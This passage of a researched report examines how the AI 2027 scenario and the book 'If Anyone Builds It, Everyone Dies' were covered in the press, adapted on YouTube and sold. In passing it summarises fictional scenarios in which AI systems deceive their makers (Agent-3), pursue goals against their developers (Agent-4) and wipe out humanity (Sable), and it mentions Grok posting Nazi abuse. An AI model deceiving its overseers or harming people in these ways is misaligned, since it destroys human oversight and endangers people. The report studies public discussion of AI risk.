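The headlines also treated new dates for AGI as a new date for human extinction, an error the correction doesn't list. The authors had changed their dates for AGI and for earlier milestones such as automated programming. They had never given a date for extinction, only one story in which it happens in 2030 and another in which it doesn't. Later AGI does affect the risk, because it gives people more time to solve alignment. But when a reader commenting on the correction asked how the chance of doom had changed,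 one of them replied that bad news about governance and good news about the technical work roughly cancelled out.

The articles were still based on real news. Kokotajlo had said in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027, and a change in his forecast was worth reporting. A headline faithful to what he and his co-authors wrote would have been that he had moved his date for AGI back by two or three years.

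The authors wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

### The later updates

Another revision, published on 2 April 2026, moved back towards the original pace because of advances in AI programming tools. Its subtitle on the AI Futures Project blog was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group's dates had become slightly earlier again. He thought it was more important that the evidence had improved enough to make the team somewhat more confident. The original model had relied on measurements of how long a programming task AI could complete, and the new one also drew on AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up human researchers.

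Neither update seems to have produced headlines like January's, though that is hard to prove. The group's own followers did notice April's post, which got 165 likes on the blog, compared with 65 for January's correction. But subscribers to a forecasting blog were the people least likely to need either post. A newspaper reader who saw in January that an expert had pushed back his forecast of an AI apocalypse may well not know that he has since moved it earlier.

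The December revision was easier to write about because it could be presented as forecasters admitting a mistake, and it came as 2027 was getting close. A forecast slightly earlier than the one from the spring gives an editor little to report. If the press covers only the surprising revisions, it will mislead readers over time even if every article is accurate, because they will see the forecast move in one direction and not the other.

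### The sequel

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It describes a scenario its authors want to happen, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. The year in the title therefore has a different meaning from the one in *AI 2027*, but someone who remembered January's headlines could easily take 2040 for another postponement.

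Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) avoided that mistake by calling the plan a "prescription" in its first sentence. Axios had seen the essay before publication and explained the proposals through interviews with Kokotajlo and Larsen, without an outside expert. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, so that others could check their work. Axios also listed political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety.

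Fifteen months after AI 2027 was published, Axios described it as a report "predicting dire outcomes from AI development" that Vance had read and that had attracted attention among researchers and in the media. Axios did not mention the disputed date, the revisions or the second ending.

The Washington Post ran an article by Nitasha Tiku the same day under the headline "He warned AI could lead to extinction. Now he says there's a better path". Kokotajlo had already preferred the decision to slow down when he published AI 2027, though the word "now" suggests a change of heart. He and his colleagues were now recommending a course of action, which they had expressly declined to do in the first scenario. Chau had suspected in 2025 that the forecast was meant to build support for regulation. The sequel shows that he was right about which way their views leaned, but it doesn't show that they had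 distorted their forecast to support those views.

In an 80,000 Hours announcement of an interview about the plan, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox gave a fuller account of the earlier work. They wrote that AI 2027 had ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They also called it "a scenario read by millions", though "visited" would have been safer than "read".

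Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good even if the audience was "probably not going to listen". He later discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast, where the host, Kevin Frazier, asked why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

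## Video adaptations of the two works

YouTube viewers could watch the whole story of AI 2027 with both endings, while newspaper readers usually got a few of its events and at most one ending. The makers of one film about AI 2027 had expected at most 50,000 views. By March 2026 the film had passed ten million, about thirty times as many as the YouTube version of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander.

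### We're Not Ready for Superintelligence

80,000 Hours had published articles, newsletters and very long podcasts for more than a decade before it started making films. In the summer of 2025, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced AI in Context, its new YouTube channel about the risks of advanced AI. Messinger runs the video team, and Floyd, a former actor, presents the films. He retells AI 2027 in the channel's first long film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, released on 9 July 2025.

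Messinger and Floyd wanted a story because it would give people a reason to watch before they knew or trusted the channel. They thought a film explaining why AI might threaten humanity would depend more on viewers' existing trust. One reader of the announcement had the opposite intuition, that people need more trust to accept specific predictions than to accept an argument with stated assumptions. Both views may be right, since a story can keep strangers watching without giving them much reason to believe it. Most of the later criticism of the film was about whether it gave viewers enough reason to believe its story.

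The film lasts about 35 minutes, and the story takes up 22 of them. Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, an automatic outline of the film, shows that the adaptation kept most of the plot, including the theft of Agent-2, the leak and the committee's choice. Floyd and his co-writer, the director Phoebe Brooks, added four short explanations that interrupt the plot. One uses the early spread of COVID-19 to show why people underestimate growth that feeds on itself. Another compares Agent-4 to a company that breaks the law or harms the environment because its only instruction is to maximise profits.

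The race ending gets four minutes and the slowdown ending less than two and a half. Floyd doesn't present the slowdown as a happy ending, though. He points out that it leaves a committee of fewer than twelve people in control of most of the Earth's resources, a problem Kokotajlo raised repeatedly in his podcast interviews.

The film's largest change from AI 2027 is that it recommends a course of action after the story. Its last few minutes include a call to stop companies from building superhuman AI until they can make it safe and democratically accountable. Links under the video lead to a two-hour course, a job board and a tool for writing to politicians. The team later added a link to an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Unlike the AI Futures Project, 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, which gave it a reason to end with advice.

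### From thousands of views to millions

The film had 178,000 views by the third day and two million by 24 July. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reported a total of 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours. She posted the retrospective on 24 December 2025, but its table dates the views to "Dec 2024", four months before AI 2027 came out. This is clearly a mistake for 2025. Messinger said she had used AI models to draft parts of the post and that some mistakes might remain.

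She also wrote that views had "very much tailed off" by then. Daily views were lower than in July, but the film passed ten million before 10 March, so it was still gaining an average of more than 14,000 a day. The low end of its makers' original forecast was 15,000 views over the film's entire life.

80,000 Hours' job advertisement from May, *Open position* (2026), still gave the count as "10M+". The most recent exact number is 10,844,721, which appeared in June on *Reading Guide & Coverage Overview*, an automatically compiled page that seems to have copied it from YouTube's counter. The page is a poor source, but the number is roughly consistent with the official counts. These totals exclude people who only heard the soundtrack on Rodriguez's podcast.

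80,000 Hours promoted the film to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, an advantage few new channels have. The newsletter, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, also encouraged them to read the original. But YouTube itself supplied most of the audience by recommending the film or showing it in search results. Messinger reported that 4% of the film's traffic came from outside YouTube, or about 356,000 of the 8.9 million views. Some clicks from emails and private messages may not count as outside traffic, but YouTube would still have supplied most of the audience if the true share were several times larger.

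Another reason Messinger thought the newsletter wasn't decisive was that the video's click-through rate (the share of people who click on a video when YouTube shows it to them) rose over time. Many of the first viewers were newsletter subscribers who already knew 80,000 Hours, and the strangers YouTube showed the video to later were more likely to click.

The team helped this along by constantly changing the title and thumbnail. YouTube lets a channel show different versions to different people and compare the results. For each film, the team tries dozens of thumbnails, most of them made after the release, and runs each test for about six hours because earlier results often shift. Someone checks the numbers almost continuously for the first few days. The team found that large text worked well and graphs worked surprisingly well, while the presenter's face only sometimes helped. Messinger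 called this testing crucial. She didn't say how many views it had added, which would be hard to measure because YouTube was looking for the right audience at the same time.

She gave much of the credit to Brooks, who came from the film world and made the video look professional. The team had aimed for the style of the news site Vox's explanatory videos but ended up with a more cinematic one, partly by accident. They made the film in about nine weeks, including three days of shooting and four and a half weeks of editing. Some viewers guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

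Of the YouTube viewers who rated the film, 97.3% clicked "like", though likes amounted to only about 4% of views. People who disliked the film enough to leave after a minute probably didn't rate it. One LessWrong reader who already knew the scenario wrote that the film had moved them more than the text had. Someone else showed it to acquaintances who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

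Messinger put average viewing at 29% of the film, or about ten minutes. Dividing the watch hours by the views gives 9.4 minutes. By the ten-minute mark, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, but the chapter in which Agent-3 deceives its makers doesn't start for another two minutes. The first ending begins at 20:07, and Floyd turns to disagreement among experts at 26:30. With an average of ten minutes, at most half of the views can have reached the first ending and at most 38% the part about experts, unless people skipped ahead. The true shares must be lower, because these limits assume that everyone else left immediately. Still, a third of the 8.9 million views would be almost three million, so many people may well have seen most of the film.

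### The cost

Messinger estimated that the film cost about $160,000. Roughly $50,000 of this was direct spending, and the rest was her valuation of about 450 hours of staff time. Three months earlier, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) had reported a total of $126,000 in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, using figures that Floyd gave them. The direct costs are almost identical in the two estimates, so the difference comes from how 80,000 Hours valued its employees' time.

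At $160,000, each watch hour cost about $0.11, and at $126,000 it would have cost $0.09. Abramovitch and Austin calculated that a dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys about eight minutes of viewing, and that a Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same per minute. The film got around 525 minutes per dollar. People also chose to watch it, whereas many people who see an advertisement are just waiting for it to end.

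Abramovitch and Austin estimated the value of each channel's viewing by multiplying its minutes by three scores: how influential its audience was, how well the video conveyed an important message, and how far the evaluator agreed with that message. They admitted that the last score was especially subjective. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker whose channels ranked low, replied that they had underestimated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten. He also proposed different quality scores, which moved him up considerably. The cost per hour is therefore much more reliable than any ranking based on the value of an hour.

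Messinger made a rougher comparison, guessing that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. YouTube viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to advise, and they probably pay less attention than readers, but few of them would otherwise have come across its work. By her estimate, the film delivered the equivalent of an hour's reading for between $0.33 and $33. She thought even the high end compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considered worthwhile, though the width of the range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about what viewers take away from a video.

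A reader who works on animal welfare asked Messinger what the team was trying to achieve, since a beautiful film that millions watch may still change nothing. Messinger agreed, and replied that the team hadn't settled on a final measure of success and so didn't know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question.

### Was it the topic or the production?

The team expected its second film to do much worse, since an enormous first success usually involves some luck. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (Messinger and Floyd, 2025) introduced the film, *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One*, on 2 October. The film is about the day that summer when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, started posting Nazi abuse and calling itself "MechaHitler". Although it doesn't adapt AI 2027 or the book, it had the same presenter as the first film and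 a similar look and budget, so it gives some idea of how well the channel could do without AI 2027.

| Messinger's figures, December 2025 | AI 2027 film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | About 1.4 million | About 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
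| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The AI 2027 film had more than three times as many views as the Grok film. It had been out for three months longer, but that doesn't explain the difference. Messinger noted that it got more views on most days even after the Grok film came out. People also shared it more in group chats and on social media. She guessed that the Grok film did less well because its emotional climax was weaker and because a channel's second film is less exciting than its first.

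Production clearly mattered too. The Grok film's 2.7 million views were still 54 times the most the team had expected for its first film. But the Grok film's success wasn't due to production alone, because it could draw on the subscribers AI 2027 had brought in. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known educators, also told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger could see no clear effect on views, though she thought he had probably helped the channel gain subscribers.

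The higher share watched suggests that the Grok film held people's attention better, but the figures aren't fully consistent. One commenter used the percentages to calculate average viewing times of about ten minutes for the AI 2027 film and 13.5 for the Grok film, whereas dividing watch hours by views gives 9.4 and 9.3 minutes. The cost per hour is also slightly off, since $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. Messinger had assumed that the Grok film took as many staff hours as the first one, without asking her colleagues again. None of this affects the large gap in views.

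Other channels allow the opposite comparison, with the same topic but different production. Messinger called a BBC film about AI 2027 an outlier success for the broadcaster, and noted that the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan's *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future* did 8.1 times as well as her average video. Neither involved Brooks or Floyd. So the topic probably attracted people whoever presented it, and the 80,000 Hours team then made better use of that interest than others did. But Messinger picked out these successes, and AI 2027 videos that hardly anyone watched would be easy to miss.

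A video by Drew Spartz's channel Species was an even bigger hit. People concerned about AI risk said it had reached eight million views in three weeks, much faster than the 80,000 Hours film. They mentioned it alongside that film as another success for AI safety videos, not as an adaptation of AI 2027 or the book, so its views don't belong in either work's total. But it shows that AI 2027 wasn't the only way to interest millions of people in the dangers of AI, and some of the scenario's apparent appeal may have come from a general interest in the subject that summer.

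### What critics disliked

The most detailed criticism was that the film left out three caveats that belong in any discussion of AI 2027. According to this critic, the film should have told viewers that the forecast rests on its authors' own guesses, and that the structure of their model largely determined its results whatever data they put in. It should also have mentioned that Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis considered it misguided to predict the abilities of future AI from the task-length measurements behind the forecast, which came from the research group METR.

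Floyd does say in the film that he is sceptical about the exact course of events, and he reports predictions that full automation and superhuman AI may not come until 2031 or later. The description under the video links to an update of the AI 2027 model and to Kokotajlo's announcement that his median had moved to 2028. But none of this shows viewers how much of the forecast is judgement, which was the critic's main point. The discussion of expert opinion also doesn't start until 26:30, by which time most viewers had probably left.

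The critic also objected to how the film treats that opinion. Video Highlight's outline summarises the claim as a disagreement about when a "wild future" will come, not whether it will. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't directly contradict the film, because someone can expect AGI to come from a new approach. But knowing about the survey would have given viewers a better idea of how many experts doubted the scenario's particular path, in which OpenBrain reaches AGI mostly by adding computing power and letting its AI systems improve the algorithms.

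Matt Reardon criticised the film for not making an argument. AI 2027's story has the same weakness when read on its own, but its website has research pages on the forecasts, whereas the film has to fit its reasons into a few short interruptions. The longest, on how misalignment happens, takes just over two and a half minutes, which is long enough to explain what the authors fear but hardly long enough to answer someone who doubts it. Reardon thought the Grok film did better, perhaps because its central event had already happened, so Floyd didn't need to persuade anyone that it could.

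Messinger found YouTube comments complaining that the film was alarmist and too speculative, and that it overestimated language models, which some commenters regarded as mere prediction tools. *Superintelligence?*, a critique of an AI 2027 video on a University of Texas website, similarly called the video "wildly speculative and a tad bit dramatic", but added that this was probably the point. Messinger listed the complaints about her film in a table without answering them there, which annoyed at least one critic who wanted her to address the charge of speculation.

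Other commenters disliked the story's emphasis on rivalry between the United States and China. The film took this emphasis from AI 2027, where fear of losing to China is the committee's main reason to continue with Agent-4, so Floyd would have needed a different plot to remove it. The emphasis may matter more as the channel looks for viewers abroad. 80,000 Hours advertised in May 2026 for someone to bring its videos to Chinese platforms such as Bilibili and WeChat. Chinese news sites had already run a summary of AI 2027 that left out the rivalry.

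Some people objected to the film's link to the 80,000 Hours job board. One of them followed it in the week of the release and found that three of the top five positions were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The film retells a scenario by a man who left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it, and many in its young, inexperienced audience might take the first suggestion they saw. A staff member replied that the board doesn't list jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies, only those that 80,000 Hours believes can contribute to safety. The critic had already argued in his complaint that safety work at these companies has often helped them sell products, and that people who joined OpenAI to make it safer had since left in large numbers.

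Another viewer worried that the film would leave people feeling helpless. Messinger partly agreed, writing in the retrospective that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what.

### The BBC's version

BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) came out on 1 August, three weeks after the 80,000 Hours film, and lasts just over eight minutes. The BBC illustrated the scenario with AI-generated video scenes. Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* recommended the film to Indian readers, adding "the irony!" in brackets.

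To save time, the BBC begins in 2027 with Agent-3 and skips the previous two years. It leaves out the theft of Agent-2, so the Chinese company is simply two months behind. It also leaves out the leaked memo and the committee. The safety team asks to go back to the older model, others at the company say this is too risky with China catching up, and the story moves on. Unlike readers of AI 2027, BBC viewers don't choose an ending. They watch the race as though it were the only possible outcome until the last minute or so, when Thomas Larsen describes the slowdown in an interview. He says it turns out well but is still very frightening, because so few people end up with so much power.

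The BBC also moved the paper's extinction date from 2030 to the mid-2030s, and the chapter list under the video gives 2035. According to the video's description, the paper predicts extinction "within a decade" of AI going rogue in 2027. The Free Press Journal turned this into a prediction that AI would destroy humanity by 2037. A BBC article in West African Pidgin was headlined *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?* ("Is this how AI might destroy people in 2027?").

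The BBC did better than 80,000 Hours at presenting a critic. Gary Marcus appears at 5:39, and the section with his objections lasts 74 seconds, about 15% of the film. He says that the scenario is not impossible but extremely unlikely to happen soon. He was kinder than he had been in his newsletter, praising the document for being vivid enough to make people think and hoping that it would motivate them to work on regulation and treaties. The BBC covered the story, an objection to it and the other ending in eight minutes, whereas the first eight minutes of the 80,000 Hours film make up less than a quarter of it and include none of those objections.

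The narrator's own summary of the critics is less reliable. He says that the paper fails to explain how its AI agents make huge leaps in intelligence. The AI 2027 website has long explanations of this, which critics have good reasons to doubt, but a viewer would think there were none. He also mentions driverless cars, which enthusiasts had expected to fill the streets ten years earlier and which were only beginning to appear in some cities. That is a fair warning about forecasts in general, but it applies less well to the scenario's central claim, because AI systems, unlike cars, can help develop their successors.

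The BBC called AI 2027 a prediction throughout, as many newspapers did. The BBC and 80,000 Hours each had an interview with one of the authors that they could have used to explain early on what the year in the title meant.

### The film of the book

After two films, Messinger and Floyd felt they had only approached their central message indirectly. They wanted to go through, at least once, a complete argument for why people might lose control of AI, and in *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) joked that Yudkowsky and Soares had conveniently just written one. Choosing their argument also answered Reardon, whether or not the filmmakers had him in mind. They released the film on 10 March 2026, five months after the one about Grok. They had deliberately avoided publishing around the holidays and had given themselves much longer to write it.

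80,000 Hours' *Our videos* introduces the film as the story of Yudkowsky, a 21-year-old dropout who tried to build superintelligence and then became convinced that it would kill everyone. The film gives the Sable story a much larger role than the book does, because the team had learned from AI 2027 that people keep watching a story. It tells the channel's own version of the Sable story and brings in the argument and research on current AI systems along the way.

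Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, hoping to understand his whole worldview and not just get a summary of the book. He also spoke to three people with differing opinions of the book: Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress; Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump; and Dwarkesh Patel, whom the team called its "rival influencer". Viewers of the AI 2027 film had complained that it didn't deal seriously with disagreement. This time the team included disagreement in the film and planned for Floyd to give his own conclusion.

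In 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), Floyd wrote that he found the book compelling and was more worried after reading it. But he and Messinger didn't agree with everything in it, and they gave the film a more hopeful ending. They pointed out that humanity has kept nuclear weapons on high alert for decades and has so far survived. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers won't be able to learn from their mistakes with superintelligence, while the nuclear powers had several narrow escapes to learn from.

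The team had also built a new web page for people who wanted to know what to do next, with separate advice for those who needed background, skills or a job. They built it in response to the earlier complaints about helplessness, though one viewer still wanted suggestions for people who weren't going to work on AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet others who shared their concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, which individuals can't join, so any film that ends with advice to its viewers has to add to the book.

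The complaints about the story itself were new. One viewer couldn't tell what Sable did to stop its competitors, why the virus it released stopped at 10%, or why it went on to kill everyone. Unlike the book, the film makes its argument through the story, so a viewer who loses track of Sable's reasons may not find them anywhere else. Another viewer, who had helped test documentaries about factory farming, thought the film might be too technical for the public and asked whether the team had tested it on an audience beforehand.

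By May 2026, all three films had more than a million views, according to 80,000 Hours. It reported over ten million for AI 2027 and over three million for Grok, but gave no separate total for the film about "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". That film had passed a million within two or three months, a large audience for a film about a book and many times what the team had once expected for AI 2027. The AI 2027 film grew faster, reaching two million views in 15 days on a new channel with almost no subscribers. By then the team had also won the public vote in the documentary storytelling category of the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet.

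## The book on the bestseller lists

Yudkowsky and Soares began asking people to preorder the book in May 2025, four months before it came out. The film about AI 2027 gained most of its viewers gradually, as YouTube showed it to more people, but a new hardcover has less time because shops soon need the space for other titles. MIRI therefore tried to concentrate as many sales as it could in the first week.

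### The preorder campaign

Preorders would all count towards the first week's sales. Soares explained that early orders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, which affects how many copies shops stock and how prominently they display them. He therefore especially wanted orders before the first printing in mid-June and the second in mid-July.

He also asked supporters with famous friends to seek endorsements from them, preferably by 30 May, in time to print them on the cover. He asked people with large social media followings to check with him about when the publicists wanted them to post. He suggested that everyone else talk to friends and family about AI that summer, especially those likely to order a book in June that wouldn't arrive until September. MIRI invited people who preordered to two online events: a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban in August,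 and a session with both authors in September. It also held a competition to design the advertisements.

One reader of Soares's announcement asked why he had to wait four months for the book if the danger was so close, and said he would happily read a digital copy that day. A MIRI employee replied that publishers usually take another 3 to 20 months, and that a self-published version would have reached far fewer people. Several other readers disliked the cover. One had at first thought the book was self-published, and a former graphic designer posted three alternative covers, which another reader thought made the book look like a novel.

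In August another MIRI employee, peterbarnett (2025), writing in a personal capacity, posted *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said he understood why some people found Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting or arrogant, and assured them that the book was more measured.

Shortly before publication, a supporter passed on a figure of around 5,000 preorders from a question-and-answer session, half the number Soares had heard would give the book a good chance of making the list. The figure is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether it included e-books, audiobooks or orders from outside the United States.

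### How the lists work

*The New York Times* surveys tens of thousands of bookshops every week but doesn't reveal which ones, or how much weight it gives to each. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) reports that people have tried to manipulate the list for as long as it has existed. In 1966 the novelist Jacqueline Susann found out which shops reported to the *Times*, sent her readers to them and bought copies there herself. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the list's standards, said the paper now collects data on most of the books sold in the country and analyses them for signs of manipulation. He wants the lists to reflect "organic demand".

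The New York Times' *Tips on Becoming a New York Times Best-Seller Lists Reporting Store*, a leaflet for members of the American Booksellers Association, says weekly reports from independent shops are "of great importance". It also says publishers are more likely to send authors to shops that report consistently.

In 1995 it came out that business writers had hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies of their book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*. That year the *Times* started printing a dagger beside titles with bulk sales. A marked title keeps its place on the list, so some authors still think bulk buying is worth the risk.

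MIRI publicly asked many people to buy a copy each, which differs both from one buyer ordering thousands and from strangers independently noticing the book in a shop. Healy didn't say how his team treats open campaigns like this, and publishers encourage preorders for many other titles.

BookScan, which supplies the chart in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, simply adds up the sales that retailers report, without deciding which are organic. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, points out that it leaves out e-books, audiobooks, sales abroad, library sales, subscription services and copies that authors or publishers sell directly. Some smaller shops are also missing. Many of them buy from distributors, and Michigan Public (2019) reported that there is no complete list of how many copies each title has sold.

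### One week on each hardcover list

The book went on sale on a Tuesday, and the sales week for both lists ended on Saturday 20 September. Its first-week ranks therefore reflect five days of sales plus four months of preorders.

The book reached number seven on the *Times* combined print and e-book list, the ranking MIRI later quoted to donors. It was eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an online copy of the list dated 5 October. *Publishers Weekly* ranked it 13th. WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*, a news station's reprint of that chart, is undated, but its top ten matches the one Publishers Weekly (2025) dated to the week ended 20 September.

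| Week ended | *Times* hardcover nonfiction | *Publishers Weekly* hardcover nonfiction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 | 8th | 13th |
| 27 September 2025 | Outside the top 15 | Outside the top 25 |
| 4 October 2025 | Outside the top 15 | Outside the top 25 |

LibraryAware, a service for public libraries, includes the two later *Times* lists, dated 12 and 19 October, in its *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). So the book spent one week on each hardcover list. MIRI has given only the book's highest position on the combined list, not how long it stayed there.

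The book ranked 8th in the *Times* and 13th in *Publishers Weekly* largely because the two lists cover different kinds of books. Five of the titles ahead of it in *Publishers Weekly* were cookbooks, a diet guide and Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory*, all of which the *Times* ranks on a separate list. Without those five, the book would have been 8th there too. The match is partly luck, because the *Publishers Weekly* chart covers only recent titles, which is probably why it doesn't include Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 bestseller that was one place ahead of the book in the *Times*.

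The two lists don't always agree so well. A week later, Steven Pinker's latest book was 12th in the *Times*, one place above *Successful Failure* by the comedian Kevin Fredericks. In BookScan's count, Fredericks's book sold 3,767 copies and ranked 24th in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*, while Pinker's sold too few to make the top 25. Either the *Times* had sales that BookScan missed, or it gave more weight to the shops where people bought Pinker's book.

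In the same week, Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, also a warning about technology, entered the *Times* list at number 11 with 4,181 copies sold, according to BookScan. A "New York Times bestseller" may therefore have sold anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand copies in its best week.

It is unclear whether the *Times* put a dagger beside the book. The Bestseller Observatory's copy of the list has no daggers beside any title, but it may leave them out. A dagger would not prove much. On publication day, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) said that MIRI might provide copies to reading groups, and an ordinary order for a group or a company can also count as a bulk purchase.

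### How many copies it sold in the first weeks

The reprinted chart for the book's first week gives ranks but not sales. Charts for other weeks include running sales totals for several books ranked near it, and the differences between those totals give upper and lower limits on its first-week sales.

David McCullough's essay collection *History Matters* came out in the same week and ranked ninth. It had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in its second week, which means it sold 9,217 in its first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked four places lower, so it sold fewer copies that week.

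The lower limit comes from Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, which was 15th, two places below *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers Weekly gave the Nguyen book's total sales as 243,293 on 6 September. Subtracting the final week's sales from its 27 September total gives 254,183 for 20 September. It therefore sold 10,890 copies in those two weeks, or about 5,400 a week. If it sold roughly the same number each week, *If Anyone Builds It* sold more than 5,400. The Nguyen book's sales varied a little at the time, so 5,000 is a safer minimum.

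| Title | Rank in the week to 20 September | Copies that week | Copies the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poems & Prayers*, Matthew McConaughey | 2nd | 37,030 | 32,348 |
| *The Biblio Diet*, Jordan Rubin and Joshua Axe | 4th | 22,188 | 4,332 |
| *History Matters*, David McCullough | 9th | 9,217 | 5,988 |
| *We the People*, Jill Lepore | 11th | About 8,500 to 9,200 | Fewer than 3,694 |
| The book | 13th | Probably 5,000 to 9,200 | Fewer than 3,694 |
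| *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, Joseph Nguyen | 15th | About 5,400 | 6,006 |

The 25th title sold 3,694 copies in the second week. The book's sales therefore fell by at least a quarter if it sold 5,000 copies in its first week, and by about 60% or more if it sold 9,200.

A sharp fall is common for a title with many preorders, since the most eager readers have bought their copies by the end of the first week. Sales of *The Biblio Diet* fell by about 80%. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) shows that Lepore's history of the US Constitution fell to 32nd, then climbed back to 19th a week later with 4,901 copies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* didn't return to the top 25 that week, so it sold fewer than 3,735 copies, the number sold by the title in 25th place. Adding up the three limits gives a ceiling of about 16,600 printed copies by 4 October, and the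 true number was probably well below that.

The competition also changed in the second week, when 12 of the 25 titles were new, led by Kamala Harris's *107 Days* with 170,124 copies. A title that sold 5,000 copies would have ranked 12th in the week ended 6 September and 17th in the week ended 27 September. The book's sales clearly dropped, but by less than its fall from 13th to below 25th suggests.

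Soares's advisers had been right to mention the competition. The book made the list with about half the preorders they had recommended. The supporter who passed on the figure of 5,000 thought another 20,000 would make it number one, but McConaughey's book sold 37,030 copies that week. With 25,000 preorders, the book would still have been about 12,000 copies behind his, not counting shop sales.

If the 5,000 preorders had all been for American hardcovers, they would have made up more than half of the book's first-week sales on BookScan, and possibly nearly all of them. Some were probably for other formats or countries, which would make the true share lower. But it was still large enough that the campaign may well have decided whether the book made the list. MIRI (2026) told supporters in its March newsletter that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the *Times* list. It asked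 them to do the same for *The AI Doc*, an AI documentary about to open in cinemas.

Besides existing followers, the people who preordered the book may have included supporters' friends and relatives, as Soares had hoped, and people who first heard of MIRI that summer. Sales records don't distinguish these buyers from regular readers of LessWrong.

By the standards of publishing, the book did well. Friedman quotes BookScan analyst Kristen McLean, who analyzed 45,571 new titles from ten large American publishers and found that only about 12% sold at least 5,000 print copies in a year. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" probably sold that many in five days. Lindy West's recent memoir sold 1,800 copies in its first week on BookScan, despite constant coverage in newspapers and magazines. Book sales are easy to underestimate when compared with a YouTube film's views, because buying and reading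 a hardcover takes far more money and time than clicking on a video.

### The missing total

There is no reliable public figure for the book's total sales. Circana has the sales figures its retailers report, but a basic BookScan subscription costs about $3,000 a year and requires Circana's approval. Circana turned Friedman down. Authors can see their own BookScan numbers free through Amazon, so Yudkowsky and Soares could publish theirs.

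Even the exact BookScan number might be far from the book's total sales. *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week* (Hershberger, 2026) reported that Simon & Schuster had sold more than 300,000 copies of a political bestseller in all formats, while BookScan counted just under 78,000 hardcovers. The publisher's figure included orders it hadn't yet been able to fill, so the two numbers differed partly because they counted different things. Multiplying the hardcover sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by four would therefore be a mistake. *James Patterson Lashes Out at the New York Times Bestseller List* (Friedman) advises caution about any sales figure that doesn't come directly from the publisher. Even a publisher's figure can shrink later, because shops return copies they can't sell.

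The book ranked one place higher on the combined print and e-book list than on the hardcover list, even though the combined list also includes paperbacks and titles that sell mostly as e-books. This is weak evidence that it also sold well as an e-book, since the difference is only one place and the *Times* doesn't publish the sales figures behind its rankings.

Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave a 78% chance that the book would sell between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in its first year, and an 18% chance that it would sell between 100,000 and 499,999. They had no better access to the sales records than anyone else. Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* also showed an expected value of 201,991 copies. A few small bets on millions of copies pulled this average up, and most of the probability was on a figure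 less than half as large.

Before publication, the authors said that "unless the book dramatically exceeds our expectations, we won't ever see a dime". MIRI repeated this in December and added that sales would not bring it any net income, so the book had apparently not exceeded expectations by that much. MIRI's appeal to donors also listed the book's rank and honours but not the number of copies sold, though authors and publishers often keep sales figures private even when they are good.

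### Other formats, countries and languages

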